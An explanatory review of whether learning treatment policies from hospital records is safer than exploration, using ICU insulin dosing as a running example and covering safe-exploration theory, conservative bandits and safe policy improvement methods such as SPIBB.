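# Learning from existing treatment policies instead of exploration: how safe is it for reinforcement learners in medicine and other high-stakes domains?

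## Two ways to learn a treatment policy: trying actions and studying past ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which affects later ones. After each action, the program receives a numerical score rather than the right answer, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total score over time. Many medical problems involve this kind of sequential decision-making because clinicians revise a treatment as the patient changes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviews applications including sepsis, mechanical ventilation, chronic disease and the allocation of scarce hospital resources.

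A program can learn by acting and observing the results, or by studying records of what other people and machines did. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience in a video game, but in a hospital acting means treating a patient, so researchers work mostly from records, usually citing safety. Whether that reason holds depends on whether one is asking about the learning or the later use of what the program learned.

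### Insulin in intensive care

Insulin dosing is a good running example because the decision is easy to describe but hard to get right. Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, even if they never had diabetes. Clinicians lower it with a continuous infusion of insulin and adjust the rate as new glucose readings come in. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with more infections and kidney injury after heart surgery. Too much can push glucose below 70 mg/dL. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists disturbed heart rhythm, poor neurological outcomes and death among the possible consequences.

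Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The *state* is the information available at the time of the decision. Here it consists of up to 400 entries from the past seven days, covering 140 possible features such as laboratory values, drugs, age and weight. The *action* is what the clinician does to the infusion in the half-hour or so after a glucose reading. Their trained models choose among 16 options: leave the rate alone, stop the infusion, or change the rate by one of 14 steps between a cut of 5 units an hour and a rise of 5.

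The *reward* is the score that follows an action. Here it is calculated from the next glucose reading. It peaks at about 112 mg/dL and turns negative below roughly 77 and above roughly 165. The formula penalizes a reading of 40, which is an emergency, only slightly more than a reading of 300. A clinician might object to that weighting, and the objection would matter because the learner is trained to maximize whatever the formula rewards.

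Insulin given now still affects glucose hours later, so a single reward is a poor guide to whether a dose was right. The *return* adds up all the rewards from now on and gives the later ones less weight:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Frost and Harris set it at 0.999 per minute in one version, so a reward an hour away counts for 94% of its full value and a reward a day away for 24%.

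A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. An insulin dosing table and a neural network that outputs doses are both policies. *Value functions* measure how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return if the policy makes every decision from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and leaving all later decisions to the policy. Suppose a patient's glucose is 190 and falling. If Q is higher for "no change" than for "one more unit an hour", the extra unit is the worse choice, even if it would improve the next reading.

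A learner with accurate Q values would only have to pick the action with the highest one, but it has to estimate those values first. Most algorithms do this using the relation that an action's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains this relation for medical readers.

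Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

### What exploration would involve

A learner needs cases in which a patient in that state received a given dose to estimate Q for that dose directly. It can get them through *exploration*, which means taking an action to learn its effect even though another action currently looks better. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) describes the simplest method, ε-greedy, in which the learner usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random from the whole list. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, provably finds the best policy in problems small enough for a table of values, but the proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often.

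If a learner explored this way in the insulin case, with ε at 0.1 and 16 possible actions, it would raise the infusion by the full 5 units an hour at random in one decision out of 160. Over as many decisions as the Insulin4RL data contain, it would make about 2,350 of these large increases, some of them in patients whose glucose was already dropping.

Much of the success of reinforcement learning came in games and simulated robotics, where, as Riachi and colleagues point out, exploration is fast and unconstrained. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call using a partially trained policy to treat patients "out of the question". Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, make a narrower claim, that the risks are unjustifiable outside a formal trial. The qualification matters because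 medicine does experiment on people, with consent and oversight. The objection is to open-ended trial and error with treatments that can injure. Zhao notes that programs that send prompts to patients' phones can randomise quickly, which would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

### Learning from somebody else's actions

An *on-policy* learner estimates the value of a policy from decisions made by that same policy, while an *off-policy* learner can use decisions made by a different one. In the relation above, the two differ in the action they use for a′. SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, uses the action that the current policy takes next. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the action with the highest estimated value, regardless of which action was actually taken next, so it can learn from other people's data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists human demonstrators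 and conventional, non-learning controllers among the possible sources of data, and notes that off-policy methods are typically more complex and can be less stable.

Many off-policy learners still act, store the result and act again, so off-policy learning is not by itself a safety measure. *Offline* learning prevents this because the learner gets a fixed set of past records and tries no new action until learning is over. Some authors call this batch reinforcement learning, but the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that "batch" can also describe a learner that gathers new data between rounds.

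The labels matter in practice. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that studies of treatment had almost exclusively run ordinary off-policy algorithms on fixed medical records. These algorithms can overrate an action that the records do not contain. A learner that can try the action will get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but a learner confined to the records has no such feedback.

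In *behaviour cloning*, a researcher trains a model to predict what the clinician did, much as one trains a model to label photographs, and uses its predictions as the policy. The method does not estimate the value of actions. Frost and Harris applied it to their insulin data and scored how well the model separated decisions in which clinicians took a given action from those in which they did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.94 for stopping the infusion and 0.82 for leaving it unchanged, and its doses differed from the real ones by about 0.6 units an hour on average. Much, but not all, of what clinicians do with an insulin infusion is therefore predictable from the record.

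The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study, because training never requires the policy to choose an action without support in the data. However, a cloned policy cannot easily do better than the one it copies. In medicine, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* that copying experts assumes the experts were right. Their system experiments freely on a computer model of patients, fitted to the records of hospital inpatients with type 2 diabetes, and imitates clinicians only to keep its doses within a reasonable range. These experiments put no patient at risk, but what the system learns from them is only as good as the model.

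Even faithful copying carries a risk. Suppose that a clone errs in a fraction ε of the states in its training data (a different ε from the one above) and then makes H decisions in a row. Levine and colleagues reproduce a theorem showing that, leaving aside a constant, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. This is because one error can leave the patient in a state unlike any in the data, where further errors are more likely. If an expert could supply the right action in the states that the clone itself reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 24 hourly decisions with a 1% error rate, the worst case would fall from nearly six mistakes to about a quarter of one. But finding out which states the clone reaches requires letting it treat patients or simulating them well.

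### The policies a learner can start from

Every set of records comes from an *existing policy*, which the technical literature calls the behaviour policy. The simplest kind is a written protocol, or hand-coded policy. *Threshold of hyperglycaemia associated with mortality in critically ill patients*, a study of glucose monitoring in intensive care, describes a protocol in which clinicians start an insulin infusion when glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL on two successive readings, choosing an initial rate between 2 and 6 units an hour from a scale. They stop the infusion when glucose drops below 140 and consider concentrated dextrose below 70. Heparin nomograms work similarly for a blood thinner, using a clotting test instead of a glucose reading, and ventilator tables pair the oxygen concentration with a pressure setting.

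Some treatment rules depend on earlier readings as well as the current one. At the hospital in *Effects of steroid stewardship on glycemic control in acute exacerbations*, the guidance for intensive care moves a patient to the next higher insulin scale if every reading in 24 hours exceeds 100 mg/dL and two in a row exceed 160. If the state omits the previous day's readings, this consistent rule will look erratic in the data.

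An explicit, widely used rule can also be bad. On general wards, many hospitals have relied on sliding scales, which set the dose of insulin injected under the skin according to the latest glucose reading. The review *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* explains that the scale reacts to high glucose but does nothing to prevent it. A position statement of the Brazilian Diabetes Society, *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, reports that every study comparing the sliding scale with other regimens found it inferior, and advises against using the scale alone. A learner that copied such a scale perfectly would have the same weakness.

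Automatic controllers are hand-coded or learned policies that run without a person at each step. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* reviews algorithms that dose insulin without waiting for the patient to announce a meal. An older learned policy can also supply training data. Frost and colleagues first trained a policy by trial and error on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They then used that policy as a stand-in for a competent clinician and trained offline learners on its decisions.

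Most hospital records reflect a mixture of treatment policies. Desman and colleagues describe insulin dosing after heart surgery as a mixture of each hospital's protocol and the treating clinician's experience. At the VA Boston Healthcare System, which treats US veterans, *A point-of-care clinical trial comparing insulin administered using a sliding scale* found two different regimens used about equally often, and clinicians there attributed the choice to personal preference rather than anything about the patient. Nambiar and colleagues write that recorded treatment may also fall short of the best because of patients' wishes, lack of time, limited experience and conflicting trial evidence.

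A fixed rule always chooses the same action in the same state, so its records offer no direct comparison with other actions. At most, a researcher can compare patients just above a threshold with patients just below it. Clinicians treat similar patients differently, so researchers can compare the results, but how far they can trust these comparisons depends on why the treatments differed. If doctors gave more insulin to patients who looked sicker, the comparison mixes the effect of the dose with the effect of the illness. The Boston clinicians' arbitrary preferences are more useful for this purpose than good judgement would have been, because they come close to assigning treatments at random. Software can also log the probability with which it chose each action, whereas researchers have to estimate the unknown policy behind a ward's records.

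### Safe to learn, safe to use

The argument for learning from records contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the learning harms nobody. The method almost guarantees this, at least for treatment. The patients in MIMIC-IV had received their insulin before Frost and Harris trained anything on the records, so the training could not affect their treatment.

The other claim, that the resulting policy is safe to use, does not follow from the first. Levine and colleagues observe that offline learning is meant to produce a policy that acts differently from the one in the data, and presumably better. Once a hospital starts using such a policy, some patients will get treatments that the old policy would not have given them. Offline learning postpones these untried actions, and the delay is useful because people can examine the finished policy, test it in simulation and reject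 it. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline learning published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment, and only three tested the policy prospectively in people.

The treatment a learner proposes, the one on record and the one a patient receives can also differ, in three ways that Zhao describes. The learner may propose a treatment that clinicians rarely or never gave to such patients, for which the data offer the least support. The record may misstate what clinicians did or when they did it, for instance if an entry shows when a drug was ordered rather than when it was given. Clinicians may also alter, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the policy followed on the ward depends on both the software and the staff.

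## Theory: what exploration costs when harm cannot be undone

Other methods besides Q-learning have guarantees that depend on endless trials of every action. Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is the reward it would have earned by always taking the best action minus the reward it earned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most algorithms with a proven limit on regret assume that every mistake is recoverable and essentially try all possible behaviours. That assumption fails when a bad dose causes permanent kidney failure.

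### Mistakes that can be reversed

Medicine lacks a property called *ergodicity*. A decision problem is ergodic if, from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for instance, cannot recover on its own.

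Insulin dosing meets the condition only in part. If the infusion rate is too low, glucose stays high, but a nurse can see this in the next reading and raise the rate. Staff can usually reverse a brief episode of low glucose with dextrose, but they cannot reverse death or the brain damage that a long, severe episode can cause. Whether an experiment is tolerable therefore depends on the dose and the patient's state as well as the drug.

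Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the learner to δ-safe policies, under which it can return to its starting state with probability at least δ whenever someone stops the experiment. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, so they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to check. On a simulated map of Mars, a rover exploring without the constraint soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that rover, one with δ set to 0.98 reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by more than twice as much, and one with δ set to 0.70 by about eleven times as much.

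Getting stuck ends the rover's exploration, so caution helps it keep exploring. A dosing algorithm, however, can continue with the next patient after one dies. Researchers often model each patient as a separate episode that starts afresh, so the learner can recover, in the mathematical sense, from a mistake that kills a patient. Only the penalty that the designers assign to death then discourages fatal experiments during learning.

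Banning a list of dangerous doses would not solve the problem, because the safety of an action can depend on how often the learner visits a state. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a case in which the same action belongs to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Similarly, one dose of a drug that accumulates in the body may be harmless while a week of doses is toxic. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause start from a set of actions known to be safe and extend it cautiously, much as early drug trials raise the dose in steps.

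### Why trying everything ends in disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove what happens to an *asymptotically optimal* learner when ergodicity fails. The learner gets a single run with no restarts, in an environment that could follow any probabilistic rule a computer can calculate. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as is possible from the position it has reached. This standard is lenient, because a policy that destroyed a patient's kidneys would still meet it if it then managed the dialysis perfectly.

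Even this standard can lead to disaster. Cohen and colleagues show that if a learner meets it, any event, such as the learner's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the learner never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a learner tries some course of action a hundred times and then abandons it. There is a possible environment that matches everything observed so far, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The learner would never find this out, so it would not be optimal in that environment. To keep its guarantee of optimality, it has to go on trying everything without limit. If each attempt at a dangerous action carries a probability of at least p of destruction, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most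 (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, this limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 1% after 5,000.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If it did, the learner could keep collecting that reward and stop exploring. Any hospital would meet this assumption.

Because the theorem covers any event, it applies to harm to patients as well as harm to the learner. For example, the event could be a death from an insulin overdose. If new patients keep arriving, an asymptotically optimal learner with free control of the pump would eventually cause such a death. But a hospital could make the event inaccessible by capping the pump's dose below a lethal level. The learner would then find the best policy only among those that stay under the cap, which seems an acceptable limitation.

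A hospital can also accept a weaker standard than success in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a learner that weighs probabilities instead. It chooses between an action that always gives a reward of ½ and one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The learner starts with even odds that the date never comes, and trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at first. If that action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever give 1 has dropped to 1 in 103, and the learner does better to stop trying it. The date may still come, but the learner will not find out because it no longer tries the action.

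### How random doses add up

A theorem about unlimited time can't be used to predict what will happen in a hospital this year, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. According to *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021), online businesses commonly follow the current policy for, say, 95% of traffic and choose at random for the other 5%. If each visitor to a website gets one decision, 5% of visitors get a random one.

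If a hospital patient's treatment involves 12 decisions, the chance that none is random is 0.95¹², or 54%, so 46% of patients receive at least one random dose. Many of those doses would do no harm. If two of the 16 options in the insulin example were dangerous in every state, about 7% of patients would receive a dangerous random dose. To limit the share of patients who receive any random dose to 5%, the learner could randomise only about one decision in 235, and it would collect random trials at roughly a twelfth of the original rate.

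Averages can hide this accumulation. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that can take either a direct route, with a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, or a slower, safe one. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onward.

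Baumann and colleagues name medicine among the fields where the main concern is how one individual fares over a long period. Their example fits chronic illness best, because the same patient faces the same risk repeatedly. It also shows that the problem comes partly from how outcomes are scored. If the return counted everything a patient loses by dying, risky doses would look much worse, though it would still average over patients.

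### Exploring on a budget

A compromise is to let the learner explore only as far as the existing policy can pay for it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web content but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. They treat this as a *bandit* problem, a simplified form of reinforcement learning without changing states. The learner repeatedly picks from a few actions, each with its own average reward, and one of these actions is what the company already does. The constraint is

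X₁ + … + Xₜ ≥ (1 − α)(B₁ + … + Bₜ) for every round t,

where X is the reward the learner received in a round and B is the reward the existing policy would have earned. In the company's case, α is 0.1.

Suppose the existing action earns an average reward of 0.5 per round and the required minimum is 0.45. Each round of the existing action then adds 0.05 to a budget. An untried action might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 out of the budget, so the learner needs nine rounds of the existing action before its first experiment. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, checks the budget before every experiment, using a pessimistic estimate of each action's reward. If the experiment might push the budget below zero, the algorithm takes the existing action instead.

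The constraint then holds throughout with a probability the user sets in advance. This adds regret in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the added regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this kind in the worst case. Their guarantee covers expected rewards, so the actual total can still fall below the required level by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) addresses this by applying the constraint to the rewards actually received.

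This constraint is sensible for a company, which can make up for one day's lost revenue on another, but one patient's survival doesn't make up for another's death. Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise, and the existing policy saves 90 in 100. With α at 0.1, the constraint allows survival to fall to 81 in 100, which is nine additional deaths. A smaller α lowers that number, but the constraint still limits only the total loss, so good outcomes for 99 patients can allow the learner to take a greater risk with the hundredth.

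Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing conservative algorithms concentrate exploration in single episodes, and that in healthcare an episode may be one patient. Their alternative gives each patient a separate exploration budget. At every step, the algorithm adds up how much worse its actions have been than those of a baseline policy, and later good actions do not reduce the total. Once the total reaches half the budget, the baseline policy takes over. They tested the method on simulated treatment for sepsis and HIV.

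A learner that always used up its budget in the first hours would learn little about later stages of an illness. The algorithm therefore follows the baseline policy for the next patient until that patient reaches the state where exploration last stopped, then resumes exploring. The baseline policy improves as data come in.

The guarantee rests on two demanding assumptions. First, any policy must be able to get from any state to any other within half an episode on average, a strong form of ergodicity that seriously ill patients do not satisfy. Second, no single exploratory action may cause a loss greater than half the budget, which rules out the possibility of a fatal dose. Where both assumptions hold, the method caps each patient's expected loss, which a cap on total loss cannot do.

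### Leaving the experiments to a mentor

A learner can also leave exploration to someone who knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares containing traps, with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, only Mentee's exploration is safe, since it could still enter a trap while taking the action that it wrongly estimated to be best.

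Plaut and colleagues score each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores instead of adding them. If twelve decisions are each 99% safe, their average score is 0.99, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all twelve is the product, 0.89. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Both the regret and the rate of questions approach zero over time if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master by standard methods in a setting without catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to learners that must also maximise reward, provided that lessons from one state carry over to similar ones. A written insulin protocol may well be learnable in this sense, but it is much less clear that an experienced clinician's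 judgement is.

### What a learner misses by never exploring

Avoiding exploration can also do harm. Suppose a hospital always gives treatment A, which works for 70% of patients, and has never used treatment B. If B works for 80%, staying with A fails ten more patients in every hundred than switching to B would. The hospital's records would look the same if B worked for only 20%, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases using those records alone, however many patients they covered. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a learner has to explore to do well in the long run, but the losses from exploring may be too great.

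How much this ignorance matters depends on the chance that B is better and the number of future patients. Giving B to 100 patients would cause 50 extra failures if it works for 20% of them. If it works for 80% and the hospital then switches, the next 10,000 patients gain 1,000 successes. With these figures, the experiment has a positive expected benefit if the chance that B is better exceeds about 5%. But the calculation weighs one patient's loss against another's gain, as the conservative bandit does. That is much easier to defend when the patients have agreed to take part and someone can stop the experiment early.

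Learning from records still depends on exploration. Zhu and Kveton note that it relies on data in which somebody has explored enough. In medicine, that exploration has usually come from clinicians who departed from the common treatment or from trials that randomised patients.

The design of the exploration matters too. Zhu and Kveton consider a policy that uses three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and require any experiment to keep at least 80% of that policy's expected reward, whatever the actions turn out to be worth. Mixing in uniformly random choices raises the rarest action's share to 20.5%. Their method gives extra trials to the rarest actions first, so every action gets at least 26% under the same requirement.

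Exploration is hard to justify when an available action can do irreversible harm and nobody can tell in advance which one. It is justified only if the existing policy has missed something better, the harm from looking for it can be limited, and no safer source can provide the same evidence. Whether exploration is justified can differ between doses of the same drug. If a patient's glucose is 190 and steady and another reading is due within the hour, staff can correct an experiment that raises the insulin infusion by half a unit. Clinicians already know, without an experiment, that raising it by five units when glucose is 90 and falling could injure the patient before the next reading.

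## Theory: guarantees for improving on an existing policy

An existing policy supplies data, but it can also serve as the standard that a new policy has to meet. Conservative bandit algorithms use it this way while they explore. *Safe policy improvement* applies the same idea to a fixed set of records. The learner must find a policy that is very probably no worse than the old one, apart from a small margin, or else leave the old one in place:

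P[V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here V is a policy's value from the start of treatment in the real environment, not in the learner's model of it. The margin ζ (zeta) is the largest acceptable loss, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the return is 1 when a patient survives and 0 otherwise, setting ζ to 0.01 and δ to 0.05 means the method has at most a 5% chance of producing a policy that leads to more than one additional death per 100 patients.

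δ limits the chance that a bad policy passes the method's test, which is easily confused with the chance that an adopted policy is bad. Suppose 100 hospitals use the method with δ at 0.05, and in 90 of them the learner proposes a policy that is too poor. Up to 5% of those 90 policies, or four or five, pass anyway. If half of the ten good policies also pass, nearly half of the adopted policies could be bad, even though the method has kept to its 5% limit.

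### One state, three doses

Imagine that a hospital has records of 1,000 patients in the same state, and that treatment consists of a single choice between three doses.

| Dose | Patients | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 760 | 80% |
| B | 45 | 38 | 84% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% |

A learner that chooses the dose with the highest observed success rate picks C. But a dose that works for only 55% of patients still has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding five times out of five. The more doses the learner compares, the more likely it is that at least one looks this good by luck. If clinicians had tried ten doses with that 55% success rate on five patients each, the chance that at least one succeeded every time would be 40%.

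Dose B is a harder case. It has a reasonable number of patients and a small apparent advantage over A, and the two main methods of safe policy improvement treat it differently.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use separate records to choose a policy and to test it. The user sets an error probability δ and a minimum performance, typically the estimated performance of the old policy. The algorithm selects one candidate policy using a fifth of the records. It then uses the other four-fifths to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. This bound exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

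The split is necessary because repeated testing produces false passes. If 20 bad policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The algorithm tests only one candidate, on records it did not use to choose that candidate.

When records are scarce, the search also stays close to the old policy, because a candidate that fits a few records too closely tends to fail the test. With a 50% limit, for example, if the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, the new policy can take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

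To calculate the bound, the algorithm reweights past outcomes according to how likely the new policy would have been to make the same decisions, a technique called importance sampling. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to turn the results into a lower bound. The strictest adds no assumptions about how the reweighted outcomes are distributed. The others, a t-test and a resampling method, need less data but can exceed the permitted failure rate.

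They tried all three on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The strictest version produced a safe improvement from 900 recorded attempts, or from 400 when the search stayed close to the old policy. When the algorithm could update its policy repeatedly and collect new data in between, resampling needed as few as 50 attempts. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed in these repeated runs were bad, well below the permitted 5%.

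In the dose example, the usual normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.756 for B, which is below A's 0.80, so the hospital keeps A. If B's success rate stayed the same, the bound would pass 0.80 at around 180 patients given B. Clinicians chose B for only 4.5% of patients, so reaching 180 would take about 4,000 records of this one state. The full method would need more, because it sets aside a fifth of the records for the search.

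*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) uses a similar test to decide when to replace an existing controller, such as a hand-coded one in a chemical plant. The learner trains on records from the old controller, is tested on fresh records, and requests more data if it fails. The method does not require access to the old controller's rule. But the failure rate is only approximately δ, and some learners never pass, so the experiments stop after a set number of rounds.

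### Deciding state by state

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object that the evidence is often good in some states and poor in others. They would rather use the learned policy where the model is accurate or the improvement is large, and the old policy elsewhere. Their method considers every model of the environment that is consistent with the data and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement:

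maximise, over new policies, the minimum over plausible models of [V(new) − V(old)]

The formula compares the two policies within the same model. Suppose the records fit two models of a ward. In one, the old policy saves 70% of patients and the new one saves 74%. In the other, they save 85% and 88%. The new policy is better in both models, but a test that compared its worst result with the old policy's best would reject it, because 74% is less than 85%. That test would also reject the old policy compared with itself, since its worst result is 70% and its best is 85%.

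Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore offer an approximation that assumes the model makes no error about the old policy's actions. This assumption is reasonable for treatments that clinicians gave often.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a simpler rule, called SPIBB, that a computer can apply quickly. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If an action occurs fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it as often as the old policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that occur at least N times. A change in one state alters the value of decisions that lead to it, so the algorithm updates its estimates and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

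With N at 30, dose C falls below the cutoff and keeps its old share of 0.5%. Doses A and B are above the cutoff, and B has the higher success rate, so B gets the other 99.5%. The estimated success rate rises from 80.3% to 84.5%. SPIBB gives nearly every patient a dose that the lower-bound method did not adopt. With N at 50, B would also have kept its old share, and the policy would not have changed.

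The copying rule also keeps bad treatments. If C had failed in all five patients, SPIBB would still give it to one patient in 200. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that can take a rare action less often than the old policy did, but not more often. It lacks the original's proof of safety, but it was safer in most of their experiments.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace the cutoff with a limit on total uncertainty. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes explain the rule in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2020). The size of the change in each action's probability is multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, and the total in each state must stay below a fixed limit. If the uncertainty is 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received the dose, and the limit is 0.1,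 the rule raises C's share from 0.5% to about 21%, because C's apparent advantage is large relative to its uncertainty. This method often finds better policies than the cutoff does, but its proven bound on the loss is weaker.

### How much data the theorem requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is no worse than the old one by more than

ζ = [4Vₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2SK2ˢ/δ)] − G

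S is the number of states, K is the number of actions, and Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible return. G is the improvement that the learner's model predicts. The first part of the formula allows for errors in that model, and G offsets some of that allowance.

Ignoring G, halving the acceptable loss quadruples N, the number of records needed for each action. Because of the term 2ˢ, N grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. N also rises steeply with γ, since a learner that looks further ahead accumulates more errors. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases N only slightly.

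For the three doses, setting N to 30 and δ to 0.05 gives a ζ of about 2.4. This guarantees nothing, because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. Reducing the first part of the formula to 0.05 would require about 70,000 patients on each dose. A bound designed for a single decision would require far fewer patients, but most treatments involve a series of decisions.

Laroche and colleagues' simplest test was a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, in which the chosen move worked 75% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.95 and a ζ of 0.1, the formula would require an N of about 33 million records of each move in each square, but they used values such as 20. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) that researchers commonly choose N by hand instead of using the value the theory requires.

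The evidence for these smaller values is experimental. On the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and trained a policy on each. A plain learner improved on the old policy on average, but did far worse in its worst 1% of runs, sometimes even with large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the plain learner relied on those few examples. SPIBB matched or beat the old policy even in its worst 1% of runs, with slight exceptions when both N and the dataset were very small.

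Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by pooling records from states that follow the same probabilities. In a game played on ice, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip anywhere is evidence about all of them. They also discard any action whose best possible result is worse than the result another action guarantees. In some test problems, each technique reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100.

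Pooling requires knowing which probabilities are equal. A hospital could pool patients with and without kidney disease by assuming that insulin acts on them in the same way, but a false assumption would invalidate the guarantee. Even when the assumption is true, an unlucky estimate affects every pooled state. Engelen and colleagues found that pooling made the worst runs worse in several problems. These losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 points in one problem, a simulated taxi service.

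SPIBB also requires knowledge of the old policy. When it is unknown, as on most wards, Simão and colleagues estimate it from how often each action occurs in each state. This reduced performance only slightly in their experiments, but their proof allows for a larger loss. Suppose a researcher sorted the 12,209 patients in Insulin4RL into 100 possible states, with 16 actions in each, and accepted an extra 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee would then allow for an additional loss of up to 89% of the largest possible return.

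### When the existing policy is a poor standard

A safe policy improvement only has to be no worse than the existing protocol, so it can still be bad if that protocol is bad. Even a copy of the sliding scale would count as one.

Laroche and colleagues used randomly generated problems with 50 states to test how the quality of the old policy affects results. When the old policy was a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best possible policy, the plain learner was safe and did better on average than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small datasets. Only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs when the old policy was nine-tenths of the way there. Copying the old policy is therefore most valuable when clinicians already make good decisions, although the learner then has the least room to improve on them.

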